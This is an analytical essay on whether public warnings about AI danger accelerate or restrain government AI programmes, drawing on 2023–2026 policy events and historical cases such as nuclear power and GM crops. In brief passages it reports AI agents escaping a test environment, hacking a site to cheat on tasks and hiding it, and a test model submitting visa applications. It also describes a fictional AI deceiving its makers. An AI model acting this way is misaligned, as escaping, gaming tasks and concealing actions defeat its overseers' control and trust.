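Stephen Cave and Seán Ó héigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 about the risks of describing AI development as a race. Their paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* argues that such talk can make governments secretive and suspicious and discourage the open discussion that safe development needs, even if no race follows. The talk can also start a real race, which gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and increases the risk of conflict between states. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested presenting AI as a shared project for the common good, and wanted AI researchers to challenge the language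 of winning and losing.

Their argument is plausible but not based on measurements, and later events only partly support it. American officials did talk about a race and then spend money, but they weren't reacting to rhetoric alone, because China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was still little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, as distinct from competing in AI generally.

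A warning about AI doesn't have to include race rhetoric. Yudkowsky, for example, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, which gives a government no reason to want it first. But the documents that most impressed Washington usually combined warnings of danger with race rhetoric.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain in 2023 is the clearest case of a government acting on warnings about danger. In April Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Its main purpose was to develop Britain's own capability and encourage businesses to adopt the technology safely. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead it, an investor who had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI". By then hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the one-sentence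 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

The British government had set aside money partly to build up British AI, but after the warnings it spent that money on studying the risks. This is the opposite of what critics of publicity predict.

In November Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States announced its own safety institute. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had ordered developers to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size.

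Ministers also used the occasion to triple their planned spending on computers for AI research, to £300 million. They presented this partly as a way to make AI safer, which is how a warning could lead to more spending on capabilities. But they had already announced a national computing resource for AI in the March budget, a week before the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that the company would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's advanced processors by the end of that year. Even if Isambard-AI had been funded entirely because of warnings, it would have added only about 1.6% as many processors as Meta expected to have.

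The hosts of the February 2025 summit in Paris changed its name from "AI Safety" to "AI Action". President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. He compared it with Stargate, the $500 billion plan for American data centres that OpenAI and its partners had announced at the White House three weeks earlier. The European Commission said it would try to raise €200 billion for AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week.

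Heads of government may have learned at Bletchley how important AI was and decided to pursue it once the alarm wore off, since the summits gave them a regular reason to discuss it. But they had stronger reasons to pursue AI by early 2025. ChatGPT had shown how much people wanted the technology, the Americans had just announced Stargate, and in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at what it said was a much lower cost. An international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published a long report on AI's dangers less than two weeks before the Paris summit, but Macron made his announcement in response to Stargate rather than the report.

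### Calls for an American AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company dismissed him, published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, that superintelligence could follow soon after, and that nobody yet knew how to control it reliably. He also thought AI companies guarded their secrets so poorly that they were in effect giving them to China. He expected the US government to take over with its own project by 2027 or 2028, and he wanted it to succeed, arguing that a comfortable American lead would leave time to slow down for safety at the critical moment.

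The essay therefore raised readers' estimates of all three things that can encourage a race: how feasible AGI is, how much it is worth, and how likely a rival is to pursue it. It also warned of danger, but proposed a national project as part of the solution. Ivanka Trump, whose father had been president and would be again, recommended it on social media that September. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund to profit from the boom he predicted.

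In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was its first recommendation that year. It asked Congress to give the government power to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating.

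The commission's recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay and resembles it closely, so he may have influenced it. But Congress created the commission in 2000 to watch China, and the commission had already held a hearing on competition in AI and other new technologies in February 2024, before he published. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission gave very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The commission can only advise, and a year later the United States still had no programme of the kind it recommended.

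In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal data, supercomputers and AI to speed up science, and the department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Trump's order opened by describing a race for global technology dominance. It also mentioned economic growth, but not loss of control. The mission is meant to apply AI to energy, materials and medicine, whereas the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had wanted the government to buy AGI itself. Some of the mission's work may improve AI, but it isn't a state project to build superintelligence.

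*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to Genesis by July 2026. That is a lot for science, but little compared with what companies spend. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) cites a projection that investment in AI will reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, or roughly $800 billion. If all the Genesis money had been spent on improving AI in a single year, it would have added about 0.6% to that amount.

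### How Washington read "AI 2027"

In April 2025, between the commission's report and the Genesis order, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* as a warning against racing. It is a month-by-month story about an imaginary American company that automates its own research. Chinese spies steal one of the company's models, and when its AI shows signs of deceiving its makers, the president's advisers choose to keep going because they fear China. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time.

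Vance told The New York Times the next month that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might have to pause, he said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would keep going and leave Americans at its mercy. He understood the danger, but competition with China mattered more to him, as it does to the officials in the story.

Others in Washington drew different conclusions. In June Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, told a hearing that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe. In August David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer" forecasts of a rapid leap to AGI had been wrong. Someone who thinks AGI is a long way off has little reason to start a crash programme to build it, so such warnings are unlikely to have made Sacks hurry.

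None of them set the direction of policy in response to the story. Trump had cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office, more than two months before the story appeared. In July 2025 his administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, which promised fewer regulations and faster permits for data centres. The plan also proposed research into making AI easier to understand and control, which is a small sign that warnings had some effect on its contents.

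The same approach continued in June 2026, when Trump signed a memo to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies and protect it from foreign theft, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The memo gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt models from several companies, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons. The same week, Trump issued an order on reviews of the most advanced models, but made the reviews voluntary. The government was already trying to move quickly on AI well before the most prominent warnings came out.

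### September 2026

Those warnings followed a bad summer for the AI companies. A group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks, and had hidden what they were doing. Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the incident frightened experts in a way earlier ones had not. Anthropic had also reported that people in several countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help them make biological weapons. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had asked the government to develop ways to pace AI development.

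In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left the industry over safety, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly shared the concern. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that sent AI shares down the following Monday. He argued that companies should slow the rate at which the best models improve.

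Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its internal systems. He also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, and that Musk also agreed. Martin writes that Google's leaders agreed as well and that the whole process took twenty-four hours. He compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since none wanted to slow down without some assurance about the others.

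This was about as strong a warning as a government could expect. It came from the people building the technology, who had inside knowledge and were asking for something that would probably cost them money. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who proposed a national project, they proposed slowing down.

Trump responded that Sunday at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) notes that he gave no details of any rules and didn't say who the negative forces were.

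Trump didn't believe in the danger, but he did believe that AI was worth winning and that a rival was competing for it, the combination that makes racing most attractive. Amodei hadn't persuaded him of this. Stanciuc reports that Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction and cited the lead over China on the Thursday, two days before the essay. Coxon's warning was in the news by then, but Trump had been promising to win an AI race since the previous year, so the September warnings gave him an occasion to repeat an existing policy.

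### "Super intelligence"

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told senators that Congress had about a year to act. Days later, on 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would now call AI "super intelligence". He thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it, rejected global control of it, and again described it as a race.

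Trump could have picked up the word "superintelligence" from AI companies' advertising without having heard of Bostrom, whose book had made it famous as a name for something that might destroy humanity. Sutskever named a start-up after it in 2024, and Meta named a laboratory after it in 2025. The new name may therefore not be an example of a warning turned into an advertisement.

A week later, on 29 September, Trump made the change official by signing the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal definition that AI had before, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to put into law. Federal offices were using the term by November, although Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to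 ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts thought it described a hope more than a fact.

The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the recent safety failures, and summarises its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance said the administration preferred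 working with AI companies to regulating them.

Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start". Two and a half weeks after asking everyone to slow down, he told reporters that if the companies worked with the president, "we can win safely". He may have been trying to be polite to a host who had been attacking him, but a listener in Beijing would have heard the head of a leading American company talk about winning.

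On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force to coordinate the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

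Most of what the Super Intelligence Force has done so far concerns safety, although its name suggests a crash programme. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, its biological risks, and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. After one of Anthropic's test models submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders told companies that the government would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. The meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

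The Force is therefore partly a response to warnings about danger, though a mild one. Trump probably would not have wanted an accord on safety or a system for reporting rogue AI without the summer's incidents and September's alarm. The alarm seems to have led him to ask the companies for some precautions while he kept his policy of going as fast as possible.

### Whether any money followed

The September warnings appear to have led to little additional federal spending on AI and few new federal AI projects by early December, judging by the main federal measures before and after them. If the critics of publicity are right about governments, the warnings should have led to more of one or the other.

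| Date | Measure | Money or new projects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion committed by July 2026 |
| June 2026 | Memo on military and intelligence use | Faster purchases of AI models |
| *12 September 2026* | *Amodei's essay* | |
| 29 September 2026 | Renaming order | None |
| 29 September 2026 | Accord with six companies | None from the government |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | No budget announced |
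| 8 October 2026 | New Genesis awards | $159 million for larger projects |

The October awards are the only sizeable sum for AI after the warnings. They total $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), which is about 3% of what agencies had already committed by July. The money went to the last eighteen projects in a first-year group of 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The announcement used the new name, but the awards completed a programme that began ten months before Amodei's essay.

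The alarm did not make it easy for the Genesis Mission to get more funding, either. Its director, Darío Gil, said in November that he had been asking Congress for more money for months (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He also rejected reports that his office had diverted money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If those reports are right, some of the growth in AI research came at the expense of other science.

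Twelve weeks is a short time in which to look for an effect, however. Of the five increases in spending on bombs, space, computing and biodefence described earlier, only two got going that fast: Stalin's crash programme after Hiroshima and the American response to the anthrax letters. Suppose someone thought in September that there was a 10% chance that the warnings would set off a large government programme. If 60% of such programmes take longer than twelve weeks to show, the absence of one so far lowers the estimate to

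(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) = 0.0625

or about 6%. Five cases are far too few for a reliable percentage, but the calculation shows why the lack of new money is only mild evidence. The first presidential budget that could fully reflect the September warnings is due in February 2027, the same month that the Force's 120 days run out.

Public records would also miss any secret spending. The Manhattan Project grew without a public budget, and the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, which both have leading roles in the Force, can spend money in secret. But they had already been told, in the June memo, to move faster, so even a secret programme would not necessarily result from Amodei's essay.

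### Moves towards restraint

Some legislators responded to the same warnings by trying to control AI. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

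The proposals differ in how strictly they would regulate AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what Amodei and the 1,134 employees had asked for.

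These proposals are only words so far, like most of what the White House has done. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, and Trump could veto any bill that does pass. Still, by December the warnings had produced three serious attempts in Congress to restrict AI and no comparable proposal for a crash programme to build it.

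In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

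This matters for the main American argument against slowing down, which is that China won't slow down. In the earlier example of two competitors, an actor that has heard the warning should start only if it thinks its rival is more than about 77% likely to start. An American official who lowered that estimate from 90% to 70% after reading *Qiushi* would go from supporting a start to opposing it.

There are reasons not to lower it that far. An essay in a party journal isn't a policy, and a country that is behind gains if it can persuade the leading country to slow down. In 2025 China's State Council launched "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030, and it was still following that plan when the essay came out. Judging by that plan, though, Chinese leaders want AI mainly for economic growth, and they could accept limits on superintelligence without giving up much of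 that growth.

Britain resumed the role it had played in 2023. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction, and called on all nations to agree that people must always keep control of it. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

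The United States and China are both G20 members, and both signed the Bletchley Declaration. But Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN in September, so he may refuse anything that binds American companies. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, but he has indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee asked for in September. Britain is therefore seeking other countries' agreement before it decides on its own law.

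## When warnings slow a technology

The bills in Congress and Britain's proposed compact can slow AI only if governments adopt them, but technologies have often slowed without being banned. The slowdown usually starts when a warning, or an accident that seems to confirm one, changes what voters or scientists find acceptable. Regulators then tighten the rules, courts award damages, lenders charge more for risky projects, or graduates choose other careers. Projects take longer and cost more, and developers drop the ones that are no longer profitable.

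Delay alone can stop a project. Suppose a power station costs $4 billion, all due at the start, and will be worth $6 billion on the day it opens. Its investors want a return of 10% a year. If it opens after four years, the $6 billion is worth 6/1.1⁴, or about $4.1 billion, when they decide whether to build. If a regulator's questions add a year, the $6 billion is worth 6/1.1⁵, or about $3.7 billion. That is less than the station costs, so they invest elsewhere.

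Dropped projects also hold back later ones. Builders usually learn to cut costs by building, so a technology that hardly anyone builds stays expensive and unproven, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The group has collected cases in which people held back from a valuable technology because of its dangers.

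### Nuclear power

From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, work began on about 19 new reactors a year worldwide. In the 1990s the number was in the low single digits, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023*. People usually blame the decline on two accidents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and in April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe.

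*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares the growth of nuclear power in 34 countries before and after Chernobyl. In its simplest estimate, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to 389 reactors (0.301 × 34 × 38), the number that Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) says the world lost because of Chernobyl.

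That number assumes that countries would otherwise have kept adding reactors at the earlier pace for almost four decades, which the American record makes hard to believe. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Policy* records that American utilities ordered no reactors between 1978 and 2012, and cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. The 87 reactors that started up between 1973 and 1987, a figure from the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy and Climate Change Mitigation* (2025), must therefore all have been on order by 1973. Because a reactor opens many years after a utility orders it, the number of working American reactors kept rising after Three Mile Island. It levelled off after Chernobyl, but that timing doesn't show that the accident was the cause, since the United States was by then only finishing its old orders.

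Much of the decline in reactor orders had nothing to do with fear. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, about 500 would have been enough, because demand for electricity grew much more slowly than expected.

Public opposition did matter, but it began well before the accidents. In the early 1960s local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar protests grew into national organisations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. It attributes this mainly to regulators, who kept adding safety rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. It does not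 establish whether activists intended this or the regulator simply had no reason to care about cost.

Italy and Germany are better evidence that alarm can stop a technology, because both decided against nuclear power soon after an accident. Italians voted against it by large majorities in 1987, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, and shut the last of them in April 2023. France had announced its huge nuclear programme without a public or parliamentary debate. Its protesters were as determined as Germany's but had much less success, and the country still gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

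Makarin and colleagues found the same contrast across their sample. Allowing for each country's own trend, growth after Chernobyl fell by about one reactor a year in the average democracy and by 0.3 elsewhere. They also found that the accident helped nuclear power's competitors. After Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were less likely to vote for nuclear power, which had not been the case before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often.

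The slowdown lasted decades but wasn't permanent. In January 2026 the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, counted 63 reactors under construction, 29 of them in China. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, has called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake", according to PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power*. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island is due to restart under a contract to power Microsoft's data centres.

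### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops allow a cleaner comparison, because the same seeds were available to American and European farmers at about the same time. American farmers planted soybeans that tolerate weedkiller on 17% of their soybean land in 1997, 68% in 2001 and 96% in 2025, according to UkrAgroConsult's *GE seed use in US sees uptick*. More than 90% of American maize and cotton is now GM too.

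The first shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe in 1996, months after the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. Europeans had little faith in food regulators, and campaigners told them that GM food was another experiment on the public. Supermarkets removed it from their own brands. The European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, and in 2015 it let member states forbid their farmers to grow GM crops, which most did. Astral Codex Ten calls this a ban, which is slightly too strong. Farmers, mainly in Spain, still grow one kind of insect-resistant maize, on around 1% of the EU's maize land or less.

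European governments restricted genetically modified (GM) crops although nobody had shown that the approved ones made anyone ill. Shoppers could choose another product at no extra cost, and supermarkets had more to lose from angry customers than to gain from slightly cheaper ingredients. But this resistance slowed the technology only in Europe. American farmers kept planting GM crops, European livestock still eat imported GM soybeans, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-science business to North Carolina.

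### Restraint among biologists

Scientists can also restrain themselves before the public is involved. In July 1974 eleven American researchers, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

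In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued rules based on their advice in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as experience suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, also opened in 1976, and announced in 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin. The warning delayed some experiments by months, and those that had to wait for the official rules by up to two years, but it didn't prevent a new industry from forming. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons, which an agreement among scientists in California could not stop.

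Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. Dozens of countries have since made human reproductive cloning a crime. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai cloned two monkeys with the same basic technique. This case is limited evidence that warnings slow a technology, because few people want a clone. Dolly was also the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the technique on people would have carried a high risk of dead or damaged babies.

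A scientific taboo can also end quickly. Climate scientists long avoided research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years, AI Impacts reports.

### Grace's case for slowing AI

Cases like these led Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, to argue in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear AI had given up too early on slowing it down. She disputes the idea that someone will always build a technology if it is valuable. Her examples include a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s even though the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria,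 but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic pressure to build things is weaker than people think.

She also thinks slowing AI would require less agreement than its critics assume. Countries held back from human cloning without a binding world treaty, because people in different places disliked it for similar reasons. The rules don't have to be clever either. Governments often slow industries by accident, and obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work.

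The usual objection to slowing down is that a rival would carry on. Grace answers with a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one version, the rival works only on speed, so a careful developer who works only on safety is certain to lose, but half of that safety work also protects the rival's AI. With the risks Grace chose, the careful developer still does best by working only on safety, because losing to a rival with a much safer AI is better than having an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. She chose the example to show that intuition can mislead, and the answer would change if the rival ignored the safety research.

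Her list leaves out technologies that people warned about and others built anyway, so it is as biased a sample as the famous alarms that started government programmes. AI Impacts also questions whether anyone was strongly tempted to build the technologies on her list. Nuclear power gives millions of people cleaner air, but the reactor's owner can't charge them for it. AI companies expect to be paid for most of what their systems do, so they have more reason to resist restrictions.

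### What separates the two kinds of case

The technologies that slowed down differ from those that sped up in several ways.

| Technology | Military value | Visible harm | Capable builders | Easy to check | Public can refuse | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian reactors in democracies | Low | Accidents | Many companies | Yes | Usually | Slower |
| GM crops in Europe | Low | None shown | A few companies | Mostly | Yes | Slower |
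| Human cloning | Low | Dead and deformed animals | Many laboratories | No | Yes | Almost none |
| Recombinant DNA | Some | None | Dozens of laboratories | No | Hardly | Short pause |
| Atomic bomb | Very high | None before 1945 | A few states | No | No | Faster |
| Rockets after Sputnik | Very high | None | Two states | Partly | No | Faster |
| US biodefence | High | An attack | Many laboratories | No | No | Faster |

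Military value best distinguishes the technologies that warnings slowed from those they didn't. A government that fears a weapon usually wants it too, and can fund it without asking consumers. Warnings have more effect where the public can refuse a product. In these cases, the products the public could refuse mostly lacked military value, but France helps separate the two factors. It had no military need for dozens of power reactors, yet it kept building them, apparently because opponents had few ways to block them.

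Visible harm can slow a technology or speed it up, depending on what people blame. After Chernobyl people blamed the reactor and wanted fewer reactors, whereas after the anthrax letters they blamed an enemy and the government paid for more laboratories. An AI that escaped from its developer might therefore lead to restrictions, while a foreign attack using AI might lead to a larger military programme.

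Having few builders makes an agreement to slow a technology easier to reach, but the builders still need a reason to want one. Nuclear bombs and European GM crops each involved only a handful of builders, but the states built the bombs and the companies gave up on the crops.

Verification matters most for weapons, because no army wants to stop alone. In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout that ended up in milk and children's teeth, and the public objected. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, where each could detect the others' explosions. They kept testing underground because they couldn't agree on inspections. Public alarm can evidently restrain even a military technology if governments can check on each other. Seven cases are too few to test five conditions, though, so the conditions are a way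 of organising the evidence rather than a law.

### How AI compares

AI has great military value, which makes a slowdown harder. The Pentagon was under orders to adopt it faster before the warnings of September 2026. Most of the visible harm so far has come from AI companies' own systems, which favours restrictions. Few companies can train the most advanced models, but others can download models that are only somewhat weaker.

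Restrictions on AI development can be partly verified. Large data centres are visible from the air, but AI Impacts notes that it may be hard to tell whether one is training a powerful AI or updating a search engine. It also notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so halving the number is useful. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restrictions as effective as those on reactors might still not be enough.

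Consumers can decline to use a chatbot, but they have no say in whether a company trains a model or an army buys it. Shaming the companies might also, as Astral Codex Ten argued, do most harm to those that can be shamed, and so help those that care less about safety.

### Disclosure and delay

American states have gone further than the federal government in turning warnings about AI into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

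None of these laws makes a developer wait for permission to train or release a model, whereas a nuclear regulator can keep a finished reactor idle until its owner answers every question. The laws apply to companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million, which can easily afford the paperwork. If one of them hired fifty people at $400,000 each to comply, it would spend $20 million a year. That is about 4% of revenue for the smallest company covered and a tiny fraction of what the leading companies spend on computing.

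Legislators have tried to pass stricter rules. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on risky releases in 2025, but the final RAISE Act left it out. The warnings led both states to pass disclosure laws, but not laws that could delay a product.

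Disclosure may still slow development indirectly. If a company publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, lawyers can use the plan against the company. A frightening incident report could build support for stricter rules, but it could also speed development, because it is evidence of capability as well as danger.

### Data centres and public opinion

People have had more success delaying AI where it needs their land and electricity. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $98 billion in data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. The figure overstates the lasting effect, since some projects will go ahead later or move to another county.

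Local opposition to data centres resembles the early campaigns against nuclear power, in which residents stopped individual plants long before campaigners won a national vote. But people who live near data centres mostly object to higher electricity bills, noise and the use of water and farmland. Their success shows that local opposition can obstruct AI, but it doesn't show that warnings about superintelligence caused the opposition. Local opposition and these warnings could reinforce each other if people who dislike a data centre also come to fear the AI it runs.

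Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In a poll that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Both polls came before the incidents of summer 2026, so support for caution may have grown since. But people can favor caution in a poll without voting on that basis, and politicians care more about which issues decide votes.

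Survey experiments show more directly whether warnings change minds. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Immediate harms remained their greater concern throughout. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. But reading a few headlines may have no lasting effect, and the experiments did not measure votes or whether readers became more eager to build AI.

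Real incidents may persuade people who ignore arguments. In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened and insulted some users. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum essay, points out that some prominent sceptics, including Gary Marcus, then became more worried about AI. The essay also warns that opinion could split along party lines, as it did in the United States over climate change even as the scientific evidence grew stronger. Such a split would make restrictions harder to pass, because few laws get through Congress with only one party's support.

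### The cost of too much caution

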